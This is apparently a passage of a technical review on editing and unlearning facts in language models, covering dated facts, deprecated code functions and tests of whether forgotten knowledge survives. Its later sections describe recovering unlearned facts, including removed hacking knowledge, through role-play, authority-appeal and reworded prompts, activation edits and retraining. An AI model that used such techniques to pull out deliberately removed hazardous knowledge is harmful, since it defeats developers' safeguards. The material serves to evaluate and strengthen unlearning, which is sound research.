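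For each question, SPIKE looks for an entry with the same subject and date and a similar relation. If it finds none for 20 January 2025, for example, it tries January 2025 and then 2025, and requires a closer match on the relation at each step. If an entry matches, SPIKE adds the stored vectors to the model's state near the final layer. Otherwise, the unmodified model answers.

On the 467 filtered items on which METO failed, SPIKE answered 85 percent of the historical questions and 84 percent of the current ones correctly. ROME with METO did better on the current questions, at 91 percent. On a second set of 362 items, in which the old and new facts were dated with different precision, such as one to the year and the other to the day, SPIKE scored 81 percent on historical questions and 76 percent on current ones.

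The historical score shows that the store isn't perfectly separate. GPT-J answered all of those historical questions correctly before the edits, and SPIKE doesn't change its weights, so most of the missing 15 percent presumably comes from questions about the past that matched an entry for the present. After finding the subject, the published matching procedure also needs a date from the question, and it has no separate step for undated questions.

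Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) go further and keep the facts as text in *Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing*. Their system, TEMPLE-MQA, uses a language model to turn each old and new fact into an entry with a subject, relation, object, start date and end date, and links the entries in a graph. For each question, a language model plans the steps needed to answer it and identifies the period it concerns. The system then discards entries with the wrong subject or dates and ranks the rest by how well they match. If the best match is too weak, the model answers from memory.

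On AToKe's single edits, TEMPLE-MQA answered 97.95 percent of current and 97.25 percent of historical questions correctly. Two earlier systems that stored edits as plain sentences got 48 and 62 percent of the historical questions right, because they often retrieved a fact from the wrong period. The difference shows how much a structured date helps a search. These scores aren't comparable with ROME's, since TEMPLE-MQA can look up the old answer as well as the new one.

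The system needs that date to be explicit, so Cheng and colleagues left out AToKe's questions about the current or previous holder. As printed, the rule accepts an entry only if its entire period falls within the period in the question. That suits AToKe, which asks, for example, who held a post from 2009 to 2017, but for a question about 2023 the rule would miss an entry for Biden that runs from 2021 to 2025. A practical version should accept any entry whose period includes the date in the question.

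Other stores of corrections fail when a question is reworded. With LLaMA-3-8B, GRACE, which also stores its corrections separately, answered both dated questions correctly for 94 percent of the real changes in TimeConflict. On reworded questions, it scored exactly the same as the unedited model.

### How a new fact in the prompt affects old answers

A store that adds a written fact to the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the new text can still disturb answers about the past. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *文脈内知識は LLMの信念体系に整合的に統合されるか？* ("Is in-context knowledge consistently integrated into an LLM's belief system?"), measured this with TempRIPPLE, a benchmark of 464 facts that changed in 2025. They gave four models a sentence such as "The most recent US president is Donald Trump", then asked who the previous president was and who that person's spouse is.

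With the sentence in the prompt, all four models answered at least 95 percent of the questions about the new fact correctly. Their accuracy on the old fact fell by 1 to 3 points, for instance from 72 to 69 percent for GPT-4o mini. Accuracy fell by 2 to 8 points on questions one step removed from the old fact, such as the one about the previous president's spouse. The new sentence does not contradict the old fact, so an ideal model's accuracy would not have fallen on either kind of question.

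These losses are small compared with those from editing, but the test was lenient. Each question had four options, and the researchers drew the wrong ones at random from other records with the same relation. If the correct answer was Biden, Trump would often not have been among the options, and the question could not have shown whether the model confused the two.

Zhu and colleagues also ran a harsher test, in which the model read a whole paragraph about the current fact and then had to write the answer itself. GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about a past date fell from 72 to 57 percent, and that of Phi-4, a smaller Microsoft model, fell from 48 to 10 percent. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell by only 6 points. When the researchers removed the dates from the paragraph, GPT-4o's accuracy fell further, to 46 percent. An assistant that retrieves a page about the euro to answer a question about Croatia's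 currency in 2015 should therefore give the model the date when Croatia adopted the euro, and preferably the entry for the kuna as well.

### Several changes in a row

An office can change hands many times, and each edit can overwrite the one before. In another part of AToKe, Yin and colleagues applied all the changes in a chain in order and then asked about every earlier holder. After edits with ROME, GPT-J answered 0.26 percent of these questions correctly. Adding METO raised this to 16 percent, and MEMIT with METO reached 22 percent. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) describes the same failure after a series of edits about the world's richest person. The model gave the name from the latest edit regardless of the date in the question.

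Edits to unrelated facts can also undo earlier ones. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ForgetBench*, made up to 500 edits in a row, each to a different fact, and retested all the earlier ones after every ten. In the simpler half of the benchmark, the facts are attributes of individual people, such as an age. If Δ is the number of edits made since a given fact was edited, then

F(Δ) = share of facts still correct after Δ later edits.

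The half-life is the smallest Δ at which F(Δ) falls to half of F(0). The table shows results on four models for AlphaEdit, the method that retained the most in this half of the benchmark. The last column gives the change in accuracy from rewording the questions.

| Model | Earlier edits still correct | Half-life in edits | Effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.5% | 39 | −5.3 points |
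| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.3% | 236 | −16.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.5% | 452 | −55.9 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 97.9% | over 500 | −93.0 points |

The models that retained the most edits had the most trouble with reworded questions. DeepSeek-R1 7B retained nearly every edit, but almost only for the exact questions used in editing. After editing with MEMIT, both Llama models got no questions right and produced almost no real words. In the other half of the benchmark, multiple-choice questions about a simulated social network, rewording hurt AlphaEdit's results less, but it also retained less on three of the four models.

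ForgetBench counts the answer from before each edit as wrong, so its scores don't measure whether a model still knows what used to be true. The scores do give a developer who updates a model every month a second reason to retest old edits, because a change to Croatia's currency might last through the next few hundred edits in one model but disappear after a few dozen in another.

None of these experiments shows a method that keeps a long history in the weights through many updates. PRISM Edit's objective can take a term for each period, so a developer could recompute v\* at every change from a full list of past and present answers. Huang and colleagues tested it with only two periods, however. This approach also requires a dated record of every edited fact, which the developer could instead give to the model with each question.

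## A worked case: deprecated functions in code-writing models

Outdated facts about software are unusually well documented, because the people who change the software publish the dates of their changes. Most programs call functions from libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that other people maintain. When a library's maintainers want programmers to stop using a function, they label it deprecated. The function usually keeps working for a while, but the maintainers may remove it in a later release.

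PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, has a function called `torch.norm` that computes the length of a vector. Its maintainers have deprecated it in favour of `torch.linalg.norm`, which is now the current answer for new programs. For least-squares problems, `torch.lstsq` replaced `torch.gels` in version 1.2 (August 2019), and `torch.linalg.lstsq` replaced `torch.lstsq` in version 1.9 (June 2021). In the earlier notation, the right answer is A(q, v), where v is the version of the library that a project uses and takes the place of the date. For a project on version 1.5, the right least-squares function is `torch.lstsq`.

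### Why models keep suggesting old functions

In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries. They found 28,125 pieces of code on GitHub that called one or the other, cut each off just before the call, and had seven models write the next line.

Later papers often repeat the study's finding that 37.4 percent of GPT-3.5's predicted calls were deprecated. The figure comes from a January 2024 version of the model and covers only completions that used either the deprecated function or its replacement. Those made up 13.2 percent of all completions, so the deprecated function appeared in about 5 percent of the total.

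The share also depended heavily on the surrounding code. It was 85.7 percent where the programmer had used the old function and 17.8 percent where the programmer had used the new one. The overall figure of 37.4 percent therefore partly reflects how much code of each kind the researchers found.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons why models suggest old functions. First, public code contains many of them because programmers seldom change working programs. An earlier study they cite found that programmers eventually upgraded only 22 percent of outdated calls. Second, a model continues in the style of the code it is given. In all six open models the team examined, the old function was more probable than its replacement after old code and less probable after new code. Models had particular trouble with functions that had only moved. `torch.linalg.lstsq` takes the same arguments as `torch.lstsq`,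 so the lines leading up to either call look much the same. The old function's share was roughly 50 to 70 percent for PyTorch, compared with about 20 percent or less for NumPy and scikit-learn.

Surrounding code thus works like an implied date. A model that completes a 2019 program with a 2019 function may be right if the project still runs on a 2019 release. Some of the 85.7 percent may be correct for that reason, but the study didn't check which version each project used.

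Newer rates are hard to compare with these. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (Tran, Vu and colleagues, 2026) measured the old function's share of all completions in four small open models, all from 2024 or earlier. The share was 23 to 63 percent on a set drawn mostly from old code and 5 to 11 percent when the preceding code was new. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It doesn't report a rate for deprecated functions, but even these two models scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on unchanged ones.

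### From 145 function pairs to a test of forgetting

*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* introduced MUDAPIBench, the most detailed test of unlearning for this problem, in 2026. The benchmark starts from the same 145 pairs. The researchers searched public repositories for code that called the replacement functions, found 65,596 examples, and kept the lines before each call as a prompt.

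They then checked whether each model had anything to forget. Three small code-writing models, Qwen2.5-Coder (3 billion parameters), StarCoder2 (3 billion) and DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion), each generated five completions of every prompt, with some randomness. The researchers kept a prompt for a model only if at least one of that model's five completions used the old function. This left 81 of the 145 pairs for Qwen2.5-Coder.

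One prompt comes from a program that checks whether an object has reached its goal position. One of the five completions measured the distance with `torch.norm` and one with `torch.linalg.norm`. The other three compared the positions with other functions, such as `torch.abs`, `torch.isclose` and `torch.all`.

From the prompts that passed, the researchers built four sets of data:

- The forget set contains half of the prompts for each pair, with completions that use the old function.
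- The retain set uses the same prompts. Each comes with the completion containing the function that appeared most often in the model's own five attempts, leaving out the old one. For the goal-position prompt, this was `torch.abs`.
- The generalization set contains the other half of the prompts, which the model never sees during unlearning.
- The specificity set contains, for each forget prompt, the five most similar snippets from a pool of 100,000 Python files that call neither function in the pair.

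MUDAPIBench also measures whether a model can still use the other functions it originally suggested for the same prompt. Let O₀ be the set of functions in the original model's five completions, leaving out the old function and its replacement, and let O₁ be the corresponding set after unlearning. The score is

other functions kept = |O₀ ∩ O₁| / |O₀|,

where the bars count the members of a set. If O₀ contains `torch.abs`, `torch.isclose` and `torch.all`, and the unlearned model produces only `torch.abs`, the score is one-third.

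The score is noisy because it compares two random samples. Even an unchanged model would probably not produce the same functions in five new attempts, and the study does not report how much they would overlap. A score of 37 percent could therefore be close to the best possible.

### The lowest rate of old functions

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder in percent. The first three columns of figures are for the forget set. The fourth shows how similar the model's completions of unrelated code were to its original ones, character by character. HumanEval is a standard set of 164 short programming problems, scored by running the model's code.

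| Method | Old function | Replacement | Other functions kept | Similarity on unrelated code | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.53 | 19.61 | – | – | 51.83 |
| Random-label training | 0.03 | 0.07 | 16.28 | 15.76 | 0.61 |
| AdaLoRA-L | 0.80 | 88.01 | 5.14 | 43.81 | 4.26 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.08 | 3.93 | 21.07 | 54.93 | 42.68 |
| Gradient difference | 5.42 | 35.30 | 36.59 | 96.33 | 51.22 |
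| PROD | 12.85 | 14.81 | 33.45 | 78.13 | 45.73 |
| NPO | 13.14 | 27.39 | 35.97 | 92.96 | 53.05 |

The filter kept only prompts for which the model used the old function, so the 33.53 percent in the top row is not a general rate for this model. A single use in five attempts counts as 20 percent.

Random-label training pairs each forget prompt with an unrelated answer. It nearly eliminated the old function, `torch.norm`, because the model more or less stopped writing code. The model hardly ever wrote the replacement either, and it solved only one of the 164 HumanEval problems. For the goal-position prompt, four of its five completions were empty and the fifth made no sense.

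AdaLoRA-L, an editing method that trains the model to give the replacement, failed less obviously. The edited model solved only 7 of the 164 problems, and for the goal-position prompt it wrote `torch.linalg.norm` in all five completions. A developer who looked only at the first two columns would still choose AdaLoRA-L, because it nearly removed the old function and produced the new one 88 percent of the time.

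After gradient difference, the model still used the old function more often than after either of these methods, but it solved only one problem fewer than before and barely changed on unrelated code. The forgetting also carried over to prompts the model had not seen, where it used the old function 5.06 percent of the time. That rate was 21 percent for SciPy and 2 percent for TensorFlow.

This success is surprising because gradient difference became unstable after only a few steps in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with invented authors. The retain set probably explains much of the difference. It contains an acceptable completion for every forget prompt, and some of those completions use the replacement function. Gradient ascent, which doesn't use the retain set, cut the replacement's share from 20 to 4 percent, while gradient difference raised it to 35 percent. NPO doesn't seem to have used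 the retain set here either, so the table doesn't show whether gradient difference would beat NPO if both used it.

### How PROD redistributes probability

PROD, which Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, designed for code, takes a different approach. They had found that existing methods could make a model forget copyrighted code, but only by destroying over 60 percent of its general coding ability. Code is easy to damage, since one wrong symbol can stop a program from running. PROD therefore tells the model what to predict once the unwanted token is gone, in four steps:

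1. Record the probability that the original model gives to every possible next token.
2. Set the probability of the unwanted token to zero and scale up the rest in proportion.
3. Keep only the most probable tokens, as many as it takes to reach a total of 80 percent, and scale up again.
4. Train the model to match the resulting probabilities.

Suppose that after `torch.` a model gives `norm` a probability of 0.60, `linalg` 0.30, `abs` 0.08 and `sum` 0.02. Removing `norm` and rescaling the rest gives 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. The first two together exceed 80 percent, so `sum` drops out, and rescaling again gives targets of 0.79 for `linalg` and 0.21 for `abs`. Because these targets stay the same throughout training, training has a natural end point, which gradient ascent lacks.

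In this invented case, PROD steers the model towards the replacement without anyone naming it. But Jiang and colleagues repeat the procedure at every token of the text to be forgotten. If that text includes the opening `torch`, PROD suppresses this token too, even though the replacement, `torch.linalg.norm`, also begins with it. This may be one reason the replacement appeared less often under PROD in MUDAPIBench.

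In their own test on deprecated functions, Jiang and colleagues counted how often each method was at least as good as a rival on both forgetting and general coding, and better on one. PROD scored 0.580, NPO 0.516 and gradient ascent 0.315. But the researchers defined "deprecated" crudely, splitting each library's history at a middle version number and treating everything before it as deprecated, so the model may have had to forget functions that the maintainers still recommended.

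### Whether the replacement must appear

Tran and colleagues argue that suppressing an old function is only half the job. In June 2026 they published CURE, which adds a second term to an unlearning loss such as PROD's:

L = L_unlearn − λ log σ(s_new − s_old),

where s_new and s_old are the average log-probabilities per token of the code with the new and the old function, σ is the same function as in CoRSA's preference loss, and λ is a weight, which they set to 1. To obtain the new versions, they mostly had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite old code with the replacement function.

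Completions fall into three groups: those that use the old function, those that use the replacement, and "mismatches", which use neither. The table gives the percentage in each group for StarCoder2 on the forget set.

| Method | Old function | Replacement | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.4 | 7.2 | 35.4 |
| PROD | 11.7 | 18.6 | 69.7 |
| CURE with PROD | 4.2 | 51.6 | 44.2 |

PROD reduced the old function's share by 45.7 points, but the replacement's share rose by only 11.4 points. The other 34.3 points went to completions that used neither function, which nearly doubled the mismatches. With CURE, the replacement appeared in just over half of the completions, though mismatches were still more common than before unlearning.

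*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* argues that such completions are not necessarily failures. A programmer can check whether an object is near its goal by comparing coordinates with `torch.abs` instead of computing a distance, and incomplete code often leaves open what the next line should do. In this view, unlearning should lower the probability of the old function without specifying what the model should write instead. That is close to the delete specification, while CURE follows the replace specification.

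The disagreement is partly about what a mismatch is, and neither study can settle it because both checked only the function names in the completions and didn't run the programs. The figures partly support each side. More than a third of StarCoder2's completions used neither function before any unlearning, so counting them all as errors is too strict. But the extra mismatches after PROD were probably not all good alternatives, since StarCoder2's HumanEval score also fell from 18.0 to 14.5 percent. CURE recovered little of that loss, reaching 15.2 percent.

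Other researchers do run the code. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) first checks whether a program tries to use the recommended replacement, then whether it runs in the target environment. A working program that solves the problem another way fails the first check. A fairer method would test the program's results first, then check that it avoids the old function. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) comes close to this by scoring each model twice, once accepting deprecated functions that still work and once rejecting them. The gap between the scores shows how much a model relies on those functions.

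The evidence favours leaving room for alternatives when a developer wants a model to complete half-written programs. But if someone asks the model to update a call to `torch.norm`, a different algorithm is the wrong answer, and the output should have to contain the replacement function.

### AdaLoRA-L in two benchmarks

AdaLoRA-L's poor result in MUDAPIBench is puzzling, because the method had done well in its developers' own tests. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues) introduced it in November 2025, along with a benchmark called EDAPIBench. EDAPIBench uses the same 145 pairs and 65,596 pieces of code, but filters the prompts more strictly. Each model completed every prompt three times with randomness switched off, and the researchers kept a prompt only if all three completions used the old function.

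They first compared ten existing editing methods. AdaLoRA, a version of LoRA that trains more numbers in the parts of the model where they matter most, was the best at producing the replacement. But it changed about half of the model's function choices in unrelated code. To limit this damage, AdaLoRA-L edits only some of the layers. For each layer i, it computes

S_i = (1/n) Σ (∂L/∂w_ij)²,

where L is the loss on the tokens of the new function and w_i1 to w_in are the layer's n editable weights. A high S_i means that small changes to the layer would strongly affect whether the model writes the new function. Layers that score highly for every function presumably hold general knowledge, so AdaLoRA-L freezes them. It then edits the layers that score highly for the target function in particular.

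The table compares the results for Qwen2.5-Coder in the two benchmarks, in percent.

| Measure | EDAPIBench | MUDAPIBench |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement on the edited prompts | 98.2 | 88.0 |
| Same function choice in unrelated code | 88.1 | 43.0 |
| HumanEval before editing | 46.9 | 51.8 |
| HumanEval after editing | 46.3 | 4.3 |

The number of edits is a more likely cause of the damage than misuse of AdaLoRA-L in MUDAPIBench, since Lin, Yu and their colleague Jacky Keung worked on both studies. Lin and colleagues report time and memory per edit, about four seconds for AdaLoRA-L, which suggests that they made and tested edits individually. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* attributes the damage to large-scale editing that repeatedly pushes the model towards fixed replacements. If this is right, AdaLoRA-L can safely correct one function but not dozens, which fits the losses that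 Gu and colleagues found after long runs of edits with other methods.

ReplaceAPI, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, corrects deprecated function calls without changing the model's weights. It checks the model's output for deprecated functions. When one appears, it deletes the call and everything after it, inserts the replacement and has the model continue from there. On new prompts involving the same functions, Qwen2.5-Coder produced the replacement 97 percent of the time with ReplaceAPI and 74 percent with the editing method AdaLoRA-L. AdaLoRA-L was much better at reproducing the whole line, including arguments, on the prompts used for editing and on rewritten versions of them. On the new prompts, both methods matched the programmer's original line about a fifth of the time.

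ReplaceAPI took about twice as long to produce an answer, and it needs an up-to-date list of function pairs. It also corrects only names, so it can fail if the replacement expects different arguments. But it can't damage the model, and a user can switch it off for a project that needs the old function.

### Functions deprecated after the training cutoff

The functions a developer most needs to remove from a model are often those deprecated after its training text ended. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* tested whether these are harder to forget. The researchers compared each function's deprecation date with each model's cutoff, which is September 2023 for StarCoder2 and February 2023 for DeepSeek-Coder. They used gradient difference both for functions deprecated before the cutoff and for those deprecated after it.

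| Model | Deprecated before cutoff: old function remaining | Deprecated after cutoff: old function remaining |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 | 3.47% | 16.01% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.67% | 12.22% |

The researchers suggest that if a function became deprecated before the cutoff, the training text probably included warnings about it and examples of its replacement, so the model had already partly learned the right answer. If the function became deprecated later, every example in the training text presented it as correct. StarCoder2 also used the replacement in only 2 percent of completions for functions in the later group, compared with 15 percent for the earlier group. The difference was much smaller for DeepSeek-Coder, at 17 against 20 percent.

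The explanation is plausible, but the later groups contain only three functions for StarCoder2 and seven for DeepSeek-Coder. Differences between libraries alone can be this large. With gradient difference, 14 to 16 percent of these two models' completions of unseen SciPy prompts still used the old function, so a few difficult functions could account for the whole effect. Qwen2.5-Coder can't be used for this comparison because all the deprecations in its test came before its cutoff.

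Lin and colleagues made the same comparison for editing with AdaLoRA-L on DeepSeek-Coder and found that the date made little difference, except for slightly worse results on new prompts. Their later group also had only six functions. Editing may depend less on the date because it supplies the replacement, while unlearning relies more on what the model has already learned.

### Projects that need the old function

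Upgrading a library can break other parts of a program, so many programs run on old versions. Large projects often "pin" a library, which means specifying the exact version to use. If a project has pinned PyTorch to version 1.5, a model should write `torch.lstsq`, because `torch.linalg.lstsq` would stop the program with an error. The older function is correct here, just as "the kuna" is the correct answer when someone asks what people in Zagreb paid with in 2015.

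None of the unlearning and editing tests above includes such a question, so a model that could never write `torch.lstsq` again would not score lower on any of them. MUDAPIBench and EDAPIBench take their prompts from code that called the replacement, so the replacement must have been available to the programmer. Each prompt in the deprecated-function test for PROD names a library version, but always one from the newer half. Tran and colleagues include old code in their forget set, but they train the model to complete it with the new function without checking whether the project's library version has that function.

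Researchers who study code generation but not unlearning have built the missing kind of test. In *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), each problem names a library version, and the benchmark runs the model's code with that version. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues, 2026) describes VersionExec, which runs 316 programming tasks in two environments, one with older library versions and one with newer ones. A model does well in both only if it matches its code to the installed versions.

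LibEvoBench, from June 2026, covers 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Cipollone and colleagues took code from public projects that had pinned one of these libraries, removed a call and asked models to fill it in. Because they know which functions each version contains, they can separate invented functions from what they call anachronistic ones, which exist in some version of the library but not in the one requested. For each library and task, their overall score is

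average of B_v − 0.5 × (standard deviation of E_v) − 0.5 × A,

where E_v is the model's score for version v on functions that have changed, B_v combines E_v with the score on unchanged functions, and A is the rate of anachronistic answers. Unlearning that removed an old function everywhere would lower E_v for the older versions, so this score would register the loss that MUDAPIBench misses.

The results suggest that the models don't separate versions well to begin with. Adding the required version number to the prompt made no measurable difference in any model family, while adding the function's documentation raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. The models did better on older versions than on recent ones. Together with Wang and colleagues' findings, this suggests that models are influenced more by how the surrounding code looks than by a stated version.

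Cipollone and colleagues tested the models without tools or extended reasoning, whereas a coding agent can inspect the installed library or run its program and read the error. They argue that these checks won't catch every mistake, because an agent looks something up only when it notices a gap in its knowledge, and it has no reason to notice one when a familiar old function still runs.

A developer could use VersionExec to test for correct forgetting by running it before and after unlearning. In the newer environment, the model should use fewer deprecated functions and pass at least as many tests as before. In the older environment, it should pass as many tests as before. The second condition is hard to meet because gradient difference and PROD lower the probability of an old function regardless of the version.

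Retrieval avoids the conflict. Le-Anh and colleagues' system, CrossCoder, reads the version numbers from a project's configuration files, finds the source code of those exact versions and gives the model the relevant parts. In their tests, this worked better than supplying official documentation, which is often incomplete. Because the retrieved code matches the versions each project uses, the same model can write `torch.lstsq` for a program pinned to version 1.5 and `torch.linalg.lstsq` for a new one.

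## Checking whether the old fact is gone or only withheld

A model that no longer names the kuna as Croatia's currency may have lost the link between the two, or it may have kept the link but stopped expressing it, which is called suppression. Researchers can't read a single fact off billions of weights, so they test for suppression indirectly. They change the question, the weights or the model's internal activity in a way that can't itself supply the old answer, then check whether that answer comes back. If it does, the model still contained the fact, but a failed test doesn't prove the fact is gone, because a better test might still find it.

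### What forget quality measures

Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026) describes a test of this kind by researchers at the company and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the full figures. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on TOFU's 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then used six methods to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of those authors. NPO, the related methods SimNPO and AltPO, and RMU change the model's weights, while SPUL and ICUL only add material to the prompt.

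The standard score in this field, forget quality, compares the unlearned model with a reference model that never saw the forgotten authors. For each question, both models get a truth ratio,

R = (average probability of several wrong answers) / (probability of a reworded right answer),

with the probabilities adjusted for length. R is low if the model knows the answer. Let F₁(r) be the share of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most r, and F₀(r) the same share for the reference model. The largest gap between them is

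D = max |F₁(r) − F₀(r)|,

and forget quality is the p-value of D in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the probability that two samples from the same distribution would differ by at least that much. A score near 1 means that the test can't tell the models apart.

A high forget quality is weak evidence when there are few questions. Two authors have only 40 questions between them, and a gap of 12.5 percentage points then still gives a forget quality of 0.919. The score also uses only the probabilities of prepared answers to a plainly worded question, so it doesn't measure what the model would write if the question were worded differently.

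### Recovering forgotten authors by prompting

Scores for SPUL and ICUL fell close to zero once the model had to forget 20 authors, partly because the larger sample makes the same gap easier to detect. Gupta and colleagues therefore tested only the four methods that change the weights, using the 40 questions about two authors. A second language model wrote eight types of prompts, including role-play, appeals to authority, rewording and unfinished text to complete, and revised those that failed. A third model rated how much of the right answer each reply revealed, from 0 to 1, and a prompt counted as successful if its reply scored above 0.2.

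| Method | Forget quality | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The method with the lowest forget quality had the highest success rate, 84.3 percent. But the three methods with forget quality above 0.9 had rates not far below that, and SimNPO, whose forget quality was nearly perfect, had a success rate only 13 percentage points below that of the model that had unlearned nothing.

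These rates probably overstate how much the models still knew. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. In one of the mismatches, the judge gave 0.739 to a reply that called an author's parents an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. The study also gives no success rate for a model that had never seen the authors. Such a model would guess some answers correctly, such as an author's gender, and a lenient judge might accept others. The table therefore shows that unlearning made surprisingly little difference to this test, but it doesn't show that three-quarters of the facts survived.

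Simply translating the questions into seven languages revealed the answer only about 3 percent of the time. That figure comes from a different measure, which compares the wording of a reply with that of a reference answer. The study found scores of zero for Arabic and Japanese, but even a correct reply in either language would have scored close to zero if the reference answer was in English.

### Recovering answers from inside the model

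Anthropic researchers found a similar gap without any persuasive prompting, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report. They tested 23 models that had been trained with other methods to forget hacking knowledge, using 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Some models did little better than guessing when asked to pick a letter from A to D. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer was still the most probable on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

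The knowledge stayed hidden in different ways. In some models, including those that looked best on the ordinary test, any text about computer security triggered activity that scrambled the rest of the computation. In models trained with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO, the answer seemed to form in the middle layers and disappear shortly before the output. Neurons that are normally active on all text had become 3 to 50 times as active. In a few models, resetting several dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier activity made some right answers rank first again. For two other methods, removing a single direction from the model's internal activity raised the share of questions where the right answer ranked first from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent.

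凤凰网 also describes perhaps the cleanest test of removal, a 2024 experiment by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger. They retrained unlearned models on some of the facts the models should have forgotten, then asked about other facts that nobody could infer from the first group. Accuracy on those other facts returned to 88 percent of its level before unlearning. RepSelect's developers tested it in much the same way.

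This test can show that a model still holds an outdated fact, but the developer may have wanted the model to keep that fact as history. Suppose a developer retrains a model on the statements that Estonia uses the kroon and Latvia the lats, both of which the euro has replaced, and then asks what currency Croatia uses. A model that had correctly kept the kuna as Croatia's former currency could learn from these examples to answer with former currencies, and so would seem to recover the kuna.

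### Worst-case wording and later training

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, introduced JensUn, the predecessor of JensUn++, in September 2025. Like its successor, it trains a set refusal, here "No idea", and holds the retain set to the original probabilities. Both parts of the loss use the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q),

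which measures how far two sets of probabilities differ and, unlike the KL divergence, has an upper limit. The advantage is greatest at the start of training. If q is the probability that the model gives to the next word of the refusal, the total size of the gradient at the model's output is

2(1 − q) for KL, and q(1 − q) log[(1 + q)/q] for JSD.

A model that knows the answer rarely begins with "No idea". When the probability q of that reply is 0.01, the KL gradient is 1.98 and the JSD gradient is about 0.05. The KL loss therefore changes the model sharply at the start of training, when the retain term is still zero and can't counteract it. JensUn uses the JSD, so the forget term's gradient starts small and grows along with the retain term's.

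Singh and colleagues tested forgetting with 100 questions about five historical topics, such as the eruption of Krakatoa in 1883. They reworded each question 15 ways and asked each version both alone and after three questions and answers from the retain set. As on SUITE, a fact counted as forgotten only if the model answered no version correctly. Under this worst-case rule, 76 percent of the facts could be recovered from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct before unlearning, 32 percent after SimNPO, 6 percent after NPO and none after JensUn. JensUn also lowered accuracy on retained questions from 60 to 56 percent.

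They then trained the unlearned models further, either on text unrelated to the five topics or on the retain set, which covers the same topics but not the forgotten facts. The table gives the percentage of forgotten facts that the models produced in response to at least one wording.

| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated training | After training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, 400 steps | 1 | 48 | 53 |
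| KL divergence, 400 steps | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| RMU, 400 steps | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Training on unrelated text can't teach a model when Krakatoa erupted, so the facts that returned must still have been in the weights. GradDiff appeared to remove almost all the facts, but nearly half came back. RMU removed fewer facts at first, but few of those returned. JensUn was the most resistant, but after the default 200 steps of unlearning, training on the retain set brought its score to 23 percent, the same as RMU's. Only an unlearning run twice as long prevented this.

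JensUn also withstood a version of Deeb and Roger's test. The researchers retrained the model on the forgotten facts of two topics and asked about the other three. It answered 5 percent of those questions after 200 steps of retraining and 15 percent after 1,000. They also tried quantization, which companies routinely use to save memory by storing a model's weights at lower precision. It brought back none of the forgotten facts, although Yoon and colleagues cite earlier work in which it restored knowledge that a model had apparently unlearned.

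A method that resists retraining may still fail on some kinds of questions. The worst-case test reworded each question but did not reverse questions or ask them indirectly. On SUITE, which does both, the same method still left 14 percent of the facts recoverable. The largest model in the JensUn experiments had 8 billion parameters.

### What comes back when an edit wears off

Later training can also undo an edit that gave the model a new answer. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited 50 facts into GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and then trained it on other material. They first removed every text that shared a keyword with the edited facts, so the training couldn't contradict them. The model still lost many of the edits, but it knew about 80 percent of a comparison group of facts from its original training both before and after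 the further training.

Even when the model was highly confident in the new answer right after the edit, later training could displace it. Before the edit, "Microsoft" was the leading answer for the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, with a probability of 0.258. ROME raised the probability of "Apple" to 0.992, but after two passes through the unrelated text, the leading answer was "Intel". The model usually named something else of the same kind in this way, and rarely returned to the original answer.

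Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) found the same thing on a larger scale in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, with up to 10,000 edits to each model. Training Llama 2 on common-sense questions with LoRA cut the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits from 93 to 50 percent. The rate for 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J fell much less, from 99 to 85 percent with LoRA and hardly at all with full fine-tuning. Here too, losing an edit didn't necessarily bring back the old answer. One model edited to answer "Philadelphia" instead of "Paris" answered "London" after fine-tuning.

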